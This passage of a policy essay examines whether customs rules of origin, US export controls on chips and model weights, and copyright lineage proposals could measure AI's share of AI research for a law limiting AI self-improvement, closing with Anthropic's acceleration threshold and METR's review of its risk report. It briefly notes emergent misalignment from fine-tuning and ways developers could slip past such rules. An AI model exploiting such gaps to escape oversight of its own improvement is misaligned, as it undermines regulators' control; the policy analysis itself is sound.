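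For self-improvement, the most important feature of the test is that it applies only to companies other than the original provider. Anything the original provider does to its model after the start of the large pretraining run belongs to the same model, however much compute it uses. A developer could use ten times the original compute on post-training, with AI systems running all of it, and the guidelines would still count only one model. This makes sense for the Commission, because the provider already has all the duties, but in a law on self-improvement the same exclusion would exempt the companies that the law is for.

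### Criticisms of the one-third test

Hacker and Holweg object in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that compute is a poor guide to how much a model changes. Even a little fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, a sharp, unintended shift in a model's behaviour. Some changes use no training compute, such as new standing instructions or a system that looks up documents while the model answers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung also point to research on improving a model's capabilities without expensive retraining in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025).

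Hacker and Holweg, commenting on a draft of the guidelines, accept the high one-third threshold on the condition that a second test accompanies it. A company would also become a provider if a structured assessment of the likely consequences showed major new risks. Connecting a model to an ordinary corporate archive would not normally make a company a provider, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files probably would. The same two-test approach could work for AI assistance, with a percentage as the first test and the list of research operations as the second. A gain with only 20 percent AI content by cost would then count as AI-produced if an AI system had chosen the question and decided what entered the training run.

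The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies another gap in the guidelines, which do not specify whether successive modifications by the same company add up. Suppose the original model took 100 units of compute and a company modifies it five times, using 30 units each time. No single modification reaches the one-third threshold, but together they use 150 units. Orrick advises companies to keep track of the total in case it matters. It also notes that nobody is clearly responsible for updating the documentation of a model modified below the threshold, although fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks.

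Before applying the one-third test to AI assistance, a regulator would also have to decide which computations to attribute to AI. The Commission compares the compute of two companies, and it is usually clear which company ran which computation. But machines run every computation in training, whether a person or an AI system planned it.

### Which total to divide by

A drafter could measure AI assistance as a share of code, staff time, compute or cost. Only the first has well-known published figures.

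Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Before the company launched its coding tool in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leadership estimates that the total is above 90 percent if scripts and experimental code are included. At Google, AI generates about half of new code, according to a figure cited by Chan and colleagues. The companies may count differently, so the real gap between them could be smaller or larger than it looks.

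Even one company's figure depends on what counts as code. Production code runs the company's systems, while a script may run once and be discarded, though that run could be the experiment that led to an improvement. Length is also a bad measure of importance. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A rule based on lines of code would be easy to get around, since engineers could write a few thousand lines of routine code by hand.

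Staff time has a different problem, because an AI system works no staff hours. An Anthropic employee said it had been about five months since they last wrote any code, but their timesheet would presumably still show a full working week. To calculate the AI's share, a regulator would have to convert its work into the hours people would have needed. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, and their median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four. If that were right, an hour of work with the model would produce what once took four hours, and the AI share would be three quarters. Anthropic thinks the true multiple is somewhat lower, and METR has found that developers tend to overestimate such gains. At a multiple of two, the share would be one half, so the result is too sensitive to the multiple to rest on employees' impressions.

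Compute is easier to meter, but it needs a rule for attributing each computation. Suppose a project uses 100 units:

| Use of compute | Units |
|---|---|
| Running AI agents and generating training data | 10 |
| Experiments that AI systems designed | 25 |
| Experiments that people designed | 15 |
| Final training run, on a recipe that an AI system recommended | 50 |

The AI share is 10 percent if the regulator counts only the cost of running the AI systems, 35 percent if it adds the experiments they designed, and 85 percent if it also adds the final run. A statute would have to specify which of these costs count, and that choice affects the result more than the accuracy of the meters does. The 35 percent figure is probably the best measure of research work, but it leaves out who chose the recipe for the final run, which is the largest expense.

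Cost is the closest measure to what customs officers use, but no major developer appears to publish the share of its research budget or compute that goes to work done by AI. A law based on either measure would first have to require developers to disclose those figures.

### What AI work costs and what it contributes

A cost share works reasonably well for cars because the difference in cost between an engine and a door handle partly reflects their importance. But the price of AI work can differ greatly from how much it contributes to a model.

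In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. If that person cost $400,000 a year and the computing cost $20,000 (both prices are invented), the work would be worth $1.6 million at replacement cost, which is 80 times its value at computing cost.

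Prices also fall as AI systems improve. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on AI work and $100 million on staff in one year, so the AI share is about 9 percent. The next year, staff spending is unchanged, but the systems do five times as much work at a tenth of the unit price. The AI bill falls to $5 million, and the AI share drops to under 5 percent. A limit on self-improvement that used this measure would loosen just as AI took over more of the research.

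Most leading developers also use their own systems, so no sale sets the price. The developer with the $100 million budget recorded $15 million for AI work, perhaps the cost of running the chips, and got an AI share of 37.5 percent. If outside customers would have paid $45 million for the same work, the share would be 45 ÷ (45 + 25), or 64 percent. The choice of price therefore determines whether the project's AI share is above or below 50 percent. Customs law treats prices between related companies with caution for a similar reason. A statute for models would need to specify which price to use, presumably the one that outside customers pay.

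People's work is just as hard to price. An idea that accounts for 6 of 10 points gained may have taken a researcher an afternoon. Salaries also pay for ideas that fail, as computing budgets pay for failed experiments, and no accounting rule can easily connect either cost to the gain. A share of cost measures effort at best, not how much AI has sped up a company's progress.

### Shares across generations of models

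Roll-up causes more trouble for models than for cars, because a car does not become part of the next car. A new model usually inherits a great deal from its predecessor, including code, data, methods and sometimes weights.

Suppose each new model inherits half its value from the one before. The other half is new work, with AI contributing 30 percent of the model's total value and people contributing 20 percent. The first model builds on something that people made without AI, so its AI share is 30 percent.

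Under full tracing, the second model's share is its own 30 percent plus half of the first model's 30 percent, or 45 percent. The third model's share is 30 percent plus half of 45 percent, or 52.5 percent. If the legal threshold is 50 percent, the third model exceeds it.

With roll-up, the first model is below the line, so it counts as wholly human-made and adds nothing to the AI share of the second model, which is built from it. The second model's share is therefore 30 percent again, and the same happens in every later generation.

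| Model | Full tracing | Roll-up at a 50% line | New work only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Second | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| Third | 52.5% | 30% | 60% |
| Fourth | 56.3% | 30% | 60% |
| Long run | Approaches 60% | 30% | 60% |

Roll-up would hide even a complete shift from human to AI work. New work makes up only half of each model, and the inherited half counts as human-made, so a company whose AI systems did all the new work would report 50 percent each time and never exceed the line. Regulators would class every model as human-made, although no person had worked on any of them.

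Where the line sits also matters if the law rounds up as well, treating any model above the line as wholly AI-made. With a line of 25 percent, the first model is above it because its AI share is 30 percent. The second model then inherits 50 points of AI content and adds 30, which brings it to 80 percent, and every later model has the same share. Lowering the line from 50 to 25 percent therefore raises the reported share from 30 to 80 percent without any change in how the models are built.

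Full tracing avoids these jumps, but its result rises slowly toward 60 percent, which is AI's share of the new work (30 points out of 50). A regulator who looks only at new work gets 60 percent for the first model and doesn't have to estimate how much of its value a model inherits, which nobody can do reliably. Both are further reasons to attach origin to the capability gain. The 50 percent inheritance in this example is arbitrary. With 80 percent inheritance and the same division of new work, full tracing would take nine generations to cross a 50 percent line.

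A test limited to new work still has to cover a fixed period, because of the gap Orrick found in the EU guidelines. Suppose a developer releases twelve monthly updates. People are responsible for eleven of them, which add half a point each, and an AI system is responsible for the twelfth, which adds eight points. Judged one at a time, eleven of the twelve updates are human-made, but AI accounts for 8 of the 13.5 points gained over the year, or 59 percent.

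## Export-control tests: small-content thresholds and products of controlled tools

Trade agreements use percentages to decide which goods earn a lower tariff, while export controls use them to decide when a government can regulate foreign-made goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations can cover a foreign product in two ways. The de minimis rule covers products that contain too much controlled American content. Direct product rules cover products made with controlled American technology or equipment, even if they contain nothing American. The direct product rule is the closest parallel in trade law to a limit on AI assistance, because most AI help is work on a model, and that work doesn't end up in the model's weights.

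### One server, several answers

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* describes the de minimis calculation, in which an exporter divides the value of the controlled US content by the value of the foreign-made item. If the result is 25 percent or less, the content does not bring the item under the regulations when it goes to most countries. For a few destinations, including Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 percent. Some items have no allowance, so any controlled content brings them under the regulations.

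Suppose a factory in Taiwan builds a $10,000 server with $2,000 of ordinary controlled American chips inside. The most advanced AI chips come under stricter rules.

| Sale | Controlled share | Covered because of its content? |
|---|---|---|
| To a country with the 25% limit | 20% | No |
| To Iran | 20% | Yes |
| To a country with the 25% limit, after a price cut to $7,500 | 26.7% | Yes |
| To a country where the chips need no licence | 0% | No |
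| To Iran, if the server exceeds a set computing speed | Any | Yes |

The fourth row is zero because content counts only if it would need a licence to go to that destination by itself. If the server also contains $3,000 of American cables and fans that need no licence, the share stays at 20 percent.

Exporters have to use fair market prices. If the American chipmaker sells the chips to its own Taiwanese subsidiary for $800, it still has to count them at $2,000, because an unrelated customer would pay that much. The same principle would solve part of the pricing problem for developers that use their own AI systems.

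The rule is more generous for software. A foreign company can add an estimate of future sales to the value of its program. If the program contains $1 million of controlled American code and the company expects to sell $5 million of the program, the share is 20 percent. With an estimate of $3 million, the share would be 33 percent.

When a manufacturer uses technology or source code to design or produce a commodity or software, BIS also does not count it as part of the finished item. Trade agreements treat indirect materials the same way.

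### Reporting mixed technology

A foreign company whose technology draws on controlled American technology must also send BIS a one-time report before relying on either percentage. The report describes the technology, states its fair market value and explains how the company calculated that value. If BIS does not respond within 30 days, the company can rely on its calculation until BIS tells it otherwise. If BIS raises questions in that time, the company must wait until BIS confirms the figures.

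This procedure would suit AI developers better than a customs ruling. Philips waited 15 months to learn the origin of its ultrasound system, whereas a developer that filed a report on its AI share would know the outcome after a month. The agency's silence counts as permission, however, so an agency with few technical staff could let a bad calculation through because nobody had time to read it, although it could reopen the matter later.

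### The tolerance in trade agreements

Many trade agreements also have a small allowance, typically about 10 percent, for inputs that would otherwise disqualify a good, and some call it de minimis too. Suppose a Mexican bakery mixes a little foreign bread dough into its own. Bread and bread dough are in the same customs chapter, so under a chapter-level tariff shift the foreign dough would disqualify the bread from a lower tariff. With a 10 percent tolerance, a $2 loaf could contain up to 20 cents of foreign dough.

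Under the USMCA, the tolerance exempts the dough only from the tariff-shift test. If the product must also meet a minimum value share, the dough still counts as foreign in that calculation. The export-control threshold has a larger effect, because an item below it is not subject to the regulations at all unless another rule covers it.

Under the trade tolerance, a good that is nearly all regional can count as regional. Similarly, if people did less than 10 percent of the work on a gain, a law on AI self-improvement could ignore their part and treat the gain as wholly AI-produced. A company then could not avoid a ban on full self-improvement by keeping one researcher in a token role. A de minimis threshold for AI assistance would instead protect developers who use AI for minor tasks.

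### A threshold for AI assistance

The developer in the earlier example spends $100 million on a model, including $15 million on AI work. If $4 million of the AI spending went to AI-written training data and the rest to code and experiments, the export-control rule gives very different answers depending on how literally a drafter copies it.

| What counts as AI content | Divided by | AI share |
|---|---|---|
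| All AI work | Total cost of $100 million | 15% |
| AI-written training data only | Total cost of $100 million | 4% |
| AI-written training data only | Expected sales of $1 billion | 0.4% |

The first row falls between the two usual limits. The other rows are closer to the actual rule, which excludes design work and uses the market value of the product. Almost any commercially successful model would pass under that rule, even if AI systems had done nearly all of the research.

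A drafter could still use the idea of controlled content. BIS ignores American cables because anyone can buy them. An origin test could similarly ignore help from programs that finish a line of code or correct spelling, and count only work by AI systems above a stated level of research ability. The developer would not have to log every use of an office assistant, and the list of covered systems could change as the technology improves.

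### AlphaEvolve and the small input that matters

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write many versions of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. The company reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. This sped up one kernel, a routine that runs constantly during training, by 23 percent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

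Both figures describe the same discovery, and together they imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5 percent of training time. On a run costing $100 million, a 1 percent saving is worth $1 million, and finding it presumably cost much less. AlphaEvolve's contribution would fall below any percentage threshold based on cost.

That seems fair for a saving of 1 percent. But an equally cheap discovery that halved the training time would also fall below the threshold, because the threshold measures the price of the input. Small savings also add up. Twenty successive cuts of 1 percent reduce training time by about 18 percent, although none would attract a regulator's attention on its own.

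A faster kernel also doesn't make a model more capable by itself. Google could have used the saved time to finish training sooner, which would leave the model's scores about the same, or to train for longer, which might raise them slightly. The discovery counts towards a capability gain only in the second case, so a regulator would have to know how the developer used the time.

BIS removes the small-content allowance where even a little American content could matter. Foreign encryption technology that includes certain controlled American encryption technology is covered by US rules whatever the proportion. BIS also gives no allowance for some American jet-engine technology when it is "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" abroad. Technology that a foreign engineer develops by consulting a controlled drawing can therefore fall under US rules even if the engineer copies none of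 the drawing.

This is a helpful precedent for AI-proposed ideas, which are hard to measure as a percentage of cost. A statute could set a general threshold of, say, 25 percent for AI assistance but count any amount of a few inputs that can decide the result, such as an AI system's choice of training recipe. The word "consulted" would be too broad for models, though, because researchers ask AI systems about almost everything.

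### Products of controlled tools

A direct product rule has no percentage threshold. It covers a foreign item that is the direct product of specified American technology or software. An item can also be covered if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology. A major component is equipment essential to production, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes to include testing equipment.

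Suppose an engineer uses controlled American technology to design an etching machine, and a Taiwanese chipmaker buys the machine to make chips. The machine is the direct product of the technology and a major component of the factory, so US export controls can cover the chips even if the silicon, the workers and the chip designer are all foreign.

Each rule also limits which products, destinations or users it covers. The April 2026 version of the regulations has eleven such rules, including ones for military items, supercomputers, Iran, Russia and advanced computing chips. An item covered by one of them is "subject to" the regulations, but whether the exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

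Some of the rules also cover a finished machine because of its components. For example, certain chipmaking equipment bound for a listed destination or user is covered if it contains even one integrated circuit from a factory that relies on controlled American technology or equipment.

In 2019 the United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. But foreign factories could still supply Huawei with chips whose controlled American content was under the de minimis limit. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. In August it dropped the design condition, which closed off most of the remaining supply. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

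The current wording covers an item if the seller knows it will go into anything a marked company produces, buys or orders, or if such a company is a party to the transaction. BIS specifies that both finished and unfinished wafers count, presumably so that a factory can't ship half-made chips for someone else to complete.

The Huawei episode shows that the same Taiwanese chip could be beyond the reach of American law under a content test but covered under a tool test.

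### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied the direct product approach to AI models as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the control required a licence for exports worldwide and had its own direct product rule.

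Weights trained in the United States were easy to cover, because American items remain subject to the regulations wherever they are. The new direct product rule covered weights trained abroad if they met the definition of a controlled model and came from a plant, or a major component of one, that consisted of listed chips or computers subject to US regulations. In effect, the rule treated a data centre as the factory, its chips as the machinery and the weights as the product.

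Suppose a Kenyan company had trained a very large closed model in Nairobi on controlled American-designed chips, using code written by Kenyan engineers and data collected entirely in Africa. The weights would still have been subject to US export regulations because of the chips, and the company would generally have needed a licence to send them to another country.

In this long chain, American software and machines help a Taiwanese factory make a chip, which goes into a data centre in Nairobi that produces weights. The rule did not set a minimum share of the training that had to take place on controlled chips, and it did not depend on who had designed the model or whose ideas it used.

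Under a note to the rule, covered foreign weights included any that someone had trained further or modified "via post-training techniques such as fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". Quantization stores the weights with less precision to save memory. If a Brazilian company had fine-tuned the Kenyan model on its own data, the new weights would still have been covered.

This is nearly the opposite of substantial transformation, under which a final stage can determine a product's origin regardless of its earlier history. The drafters of the weights rule apparently did not want a small amount of further training to release a model from control, but their note had no exception for extensive retraining either. A company that used more computing power on post-training than the original developer used on pretraining would apparently have been treated the same as one that only compressed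 the file.

Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* also describes a warning sign that BIS added for American cloud companies, which were to watch for possible diversion when they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and handed over the weights. Without this warning, a foreign parent could have had a model trained in the United States and received it through the subsidiary.

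### What replaced it

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Neither reason has much to do with whether a direct product test works for model weights. Several large technology companies had criticized the chip restrictions, while some AI companies supported the rule.

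The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted replacement chip controls that would have linked large purchases to investment in the United States, then withdrew the draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. A new interim rule formally removed the weights control and its direct product rule in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The interim rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

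The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a passage from the November rule that describes the Diffusion Rule as never enforced. A drafter can therefore learn from the wording of the weights rule but not from its enforcement. No company appears to have publicly argued over whether a particular model was the product of a particular set of chips.

The new rule (BIS, 2026) restricts who may use the chips, to prevent companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or about 20 other countries. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation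 that The Vanguard USA cites. The rule does not control the weights of models that customers train on rented chips.

A data centre may need permission to change how it uses chips it already has. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats the switch from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer. A similar rule would be useful in a law on AI assistance. If a developer first used an AI system for customer service and then used it to develop its next model, the law could treat the switch as the event that requires permission or starts a waiting period.

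Export controls also include a narrow exception for systems that recommend products or content. The tool must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. Amodei's proposed exemption for safety work could use both conditions. Developers would probably complain that research rarely has a single purpose, but without the exclusivity condition they could claim that almost any project improves safety.

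The November rule also has a legal weakness. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS can legally impose all of the rule. An agency that tried to use existing export law to control how developers use AI in research would probably face stronger objections, so such a limit needs its own statute.

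### Applying the direct product rule to AI assistance

Most AI assistance is more like the machine that etches a chip than the silicon in it. The direct product rule counts contributions of this kind without treating them as materials.

The rule also covers an item made in a plant that is itself a product of controlled technology. Suppose an AI system writes a new training program, and human engineers later use it to train a model without any further AI help. The program corresponds to the plant and the model to the item, so the model would be covered. A rule that counted only AI work on the model itself would miss this case.

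A first draft might read: *A capability gain is covered if a covered AI system was essential to the work that produced it, or if such a system produced software, data or methods essential to that work.* The drafter would then specify which AI systems are covered, by name or by score on a set of research tasks.

The word "essential" would cause disputes because a developer could argue that no AI system was essential to anything it did. A chip factory cannot operate without an etching machine, but a team could nearly always write its own code if it had more time. To rule out this argument, the statute would have to define a system as essential if the work would have taken, say, twice as long without it, and someone would have to estimate the delay.

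Chips are also easier to identify, because they have model numbers, published specifications and export classifications, and buyers keep invoices. A developer's best AI system may exist only inside the company under an internal name, and it may change every week. The regulator would need an up-to-date register of such systems before it could apply the rule.

The chain also needs a limit. If AI systems write a data-cleaning program in 2026 and it is still in use in 2031, it would be odd to classify every model from the intervening years by that program alone. A drafter could count only tools from the past two or three years, or only those that contributed to the particular gain.

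Under a direct product rule, the United States claims the right to regulate a foreign-made item because American technology helped to produce it. The rule doesn't change the item's origin, so a chip from Taiwan that it covers is still Taiwanese on a customs form. A similar rule for models would identify the gains that the law covers without finding that AI deserves most of the credit. That is enough for a waiting period or a licence, but not for a statute that prohibits "AI-produced" improvements, because the rule could cover a gain to which AI contributed 5 percent as well as one to which it contributed 95 percent.

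### Would every leading model be covered?

One objection to a tool test is that it would catch almost everything, since leading developers already use AI in nearly all of their research. If any use of a covered system makes the resulting gain subject to the law, every frontier model would fail the origin test.

Advocates of such a test could reply that export controls have the same problem and deal with it by limiting what each rule covers. American technology is involved in making most advanced chips, but most chip sales do not need a licence. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), controls on advanced chips before November 2026 required licences for about 40 countries and, everywhere else, for companies headquartered in places such as China. A French hospital, for example, could buy these chips without a licence.

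| Limit | Export-control example | Possible limit for AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Only listed technology, software and equipment count | Only AI systems above a set score on research tasks |
| Product | The advanced computing rule covers listed chips and computers | Only new models above a set size or level of capability |
| User | Huawei and other marked companies | Only developers that spend above a set amount on computing power |
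| Destination or use | Iran, or supercomputers in China | Only models that will themselves do AI research |

Limiting the rule by product or user works less well for models than for chips. Chips go to millions of buyers, most of whom are of no interest to BIS. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they all train very large models, spend heavily on computing, and use their best systems in research. Such a limit would exempt small companies but cover every leading developer, so it would hardly distinguish one frontier project from another.

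The limit by tool is more promising, because a developer can control which AI system it uses. If the law covered only systems less than 90 days old, a company could avoid it by using an older system for its research. Amodei's waiting period would have the same effect. The limit by use could also work, but the developer would have to say in advance what it planned to do with the new model, and companies often decide that after seeing how good the model is.

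Limits can also change. The advanced computing rule originally covered only some destinations. Faegre Drinker notes that BIS expanded the list in January 2025, and the rule now applies worldwide, even though the rest of the package was repealed. A developer might reasonably doubt a promise that a broad tool test would stay narrow in practice.

Regulators can restrict a model by name, without a definition of capability or a theory of origin. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required export licences before any foreign person could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department allowed some trusted partners back two weeks later, and access to Fable returned on July 1, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Such letters are a poor basis for a law with criminal penalties, because companies can't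 know beforehand whether their next model will be restricted.

### Models "principally derived" from an earlier one

One legal proposal does follow influence from model to model. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) worry that a company could train a model on pirated books, use its output to train a second model, and continue until no author could prove that the latest model had learned from a particular book. They borrow the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine from criminal procedure, under which evidence that the police find through an illegal search is generally inadmissible.

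Their rule would apply only after a court had found that the training of an earlier model infringed copyright. Any later model "principally derived" from it would then be presumed tainted, and its developer would have to prove otherwise. Mukherjee and Chang would look for three signs:

- The developer started from the earlier model's weights, merged them into the new model or used the earlier model as a teacher.
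- A material part of the new model's training data came from the earlier model.
- A component of the new model, such as one specialist network among several, meets either condition.

They do not set a percentage. A court would consider the quantity and importance of what the new model took, so a small dataset that gave the new model a core ability could be enough. This would handle cheap but decisive inputs better than a fixed threshold, but it would also bring the unpredictability that importers complain about under substantial transformation.

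The three signs mostly concern materials. An earlier model could write the training code, run the experiments and propose the recipe without tainting the new model, as long as the new model learned only from human writing. The 2025 weights rule had the opposite gap because it counted the chips but ignored the source of the data. A law on AI self-improvement would need to cover both the tools used to make a model and the data it learned from.

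The proposal is more forgiving than the weights rule about later changes. A developer can rebut the presumption with records that show an independent and lawful training history. It can also rebuild the model from clean data, or use a technique that removes the earlier model's influence and pass an independent audit. Fine-tuning would not be enough. A rule on AI assistance would benefit from a similar way out, because otherwise it would cover every descendant of an AI-built model, however much work people had since put into it. But a developer can't discard a training recipe as it can a dataset, because its engineers would still know that the method works.

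Mukherjee and Chang put the burden of proof on the developer because it holds the records. They compare this with a US patent rule that, in some cases where an outsider cannot see how a factory made a product, requires the accused company to prove it did not use the patented process. The legal scholar Mark Lemley has warned that a strict version of the poisonous-tree idea could penalise valuable products that infringe nothing, and he would weigh how much the wrongful input contributed to the final product. Mukherjee and Chang answer that nobody could make that estimate for a model several generations later, so they rely on lineage. They concede that record-keeping may be easier for large companies than for small ones, and hope that standard certificates will lower the cost.

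The trigger does not transfer to AI assistance because it requires a court to find that someone broke the law, and using AI in research is legal. A regulator's finding that AI produced a gain could replace the court's judgment. The presumption would then pass to models built on that gain, preventing the kind of rounding that lets roll-up hide AI's share from one generation to the next.

One proposed remedy would transfer more easily. Courts in trade-secret cases sometimes bar a company from using a product for as long as honest development would have taken, and Mukherjee and Chang suggest the same for tainted models. For AI-assisted models, the wait would equal the time that AI saved. If a model took 12 months to develop and AI made the work 1.9 times faster, the rate that METR estimated for Anthropic's recent progress, it would have taken almost 23 months without AI. The developer would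 wait about 11 months, several times longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes.

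## Share of inputs versus cause of the gain

A waiting period equal to the time AI saved requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. The trade tests cannot provide that estimate. Customs officers add up what went into a product or identify the step that changed it, and they never need to know whether the factory could have managed without a particular supplier. But people who want to limit AI self-improvement mostly worry that AI speeds up progress, and a list of inputs does not show whether AI caused the speedup.

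This mismatch is probably the most serious objection to using rules of origin as a template for models. Trade negotiators can accept it because the inputs are often what they care about. If 60 percent of a lamp's price comes from North America, the region's workers and suppliers have received the money, and it doesn't matter that the factory could have bought the same parts in Vietnam. But few people want to limit spending on AI research tools for its own sake, so a cost share helps an AI regulator only if it fairly reflects how much difference the AI made.

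### Two inputs that need each other

Suppose people supply the ideas for improving a model and AI systems run the experiments. The model's gain in points equals the number of good ideas multiplied by the number of experiments on each. With two good ideas and five experiments per idea, the model gains 10 points. Without AI, people could run only two experiments per idea, so the gain would be 4 points. The AI systems have no good ideas of their own, so without people the gain would be zero.

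Without the AI, 6 of the 10 points would be lost, which suggests that AI caused 60 percent of the gain. Without the people, all 10 would be lost, which suggests that they caused 100 percent. The two figures add up to 160 percent because 6 of the points needed both inputs and are counted twice. Better records would not help divide those 6 points, because no fact about the project determines the split.

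| Method | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cost, with $9 million for staff and $1 million for AI | 90% | 10% |
| Points lost if this input were missing | 100% | 60% |
| Average over both orders of adding the inputs | 70% | 30% |

The last row uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that does make the shares add up to 100 percent. If the people come first, they add 4 points and the AI adds 6. If the AI comes first, it adds nothing and the people add 10. Averaging the two orders gives people 7 points and AI 3. This is a reasonable way to split a bill, but it has an odd consequence for a law. If the AI systems became able to gain 4 points without people, the split would move to 5 points each, even if nobody used them that way and the project, the staff and the finished model stayed the same.

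In one standard case, an input's share of cost correctly predicts how a small change in that input affects output. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula, which raises each of two inputs to a power and multiplies the results, with the two powers adding up to one. If AI's power is 0.3, 1 percent more AI work raises output by about 0.3 percent. A company that pays for each input according to what the last unit adds will also spend 30 percent of its budget on AI. The cost share doesn't predict the effect of a large change, because in this formula output falls to zero if the company removes either input completely.

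### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy avoids the division problem by comparing rates of progress. The version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra explains has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Second, the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

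The comparison depends on the baseline. Suppose Anthropic's models now gain 19 points a year on some index. If they gained 10 points a year on average in the earlier period, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the fastest sustained rate in that period was 12 points a year, progress is about 1.6 times as fast. The policy uses the fastest rate, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

Excluding computing power raises a different problem, because AI agents run on chips. A company that doubles the number of chips running its agents has increased both its AI labour and its compute, and the policy's wording, as Cotra reports it, does not obviously settle which gets the credit. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that the exclusion can also allow a great deal of acceleration before a company reaches the threshold. If compute grew eightfold over two years while AI by itself doubled the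 pace of research, progress would be about 5.1 times as fast by then. Someone who fears fast progress would want to act well before that point, whatever caused the acceleration.

Anthropic's statements have moved towards the threshold over the year. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's tests and risks) put AI's effect "well short of" a sustained doubling, as Kwa quotes it. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of that report, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

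METR read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

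In early November Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted text, and she bases her view on public figures. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised on November 5 that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

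A statute that copied the threshold would have to specify how sure the regulator must be that the pace has doubled. No available measurement can distinguish an estimate of 1.97 from 2. If the law applied whenever a doubling was plausible, Anthropic might have been covered in July. If it required strong evidence of a doubling, the company might still be outside it in November. The word "plausibly" in the policy concerns only the attribution to AI. The company decides for itself whether the pace has doubled, though METR has now shown that an outsider with enough access can reach a different view. In May, METR (2026) had also judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The weaknesses it listed included the small sample and the framing of a staff survey.

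### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most thorough public attempt so far to estimate how much AI speeds up a developer's progress. Its staff had access from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's summary, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, lists what they had access to: measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark results for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of acceleration, forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff.

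The headline figure of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After weighing the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At the lower end of either range, the company would be far from its own threshold.

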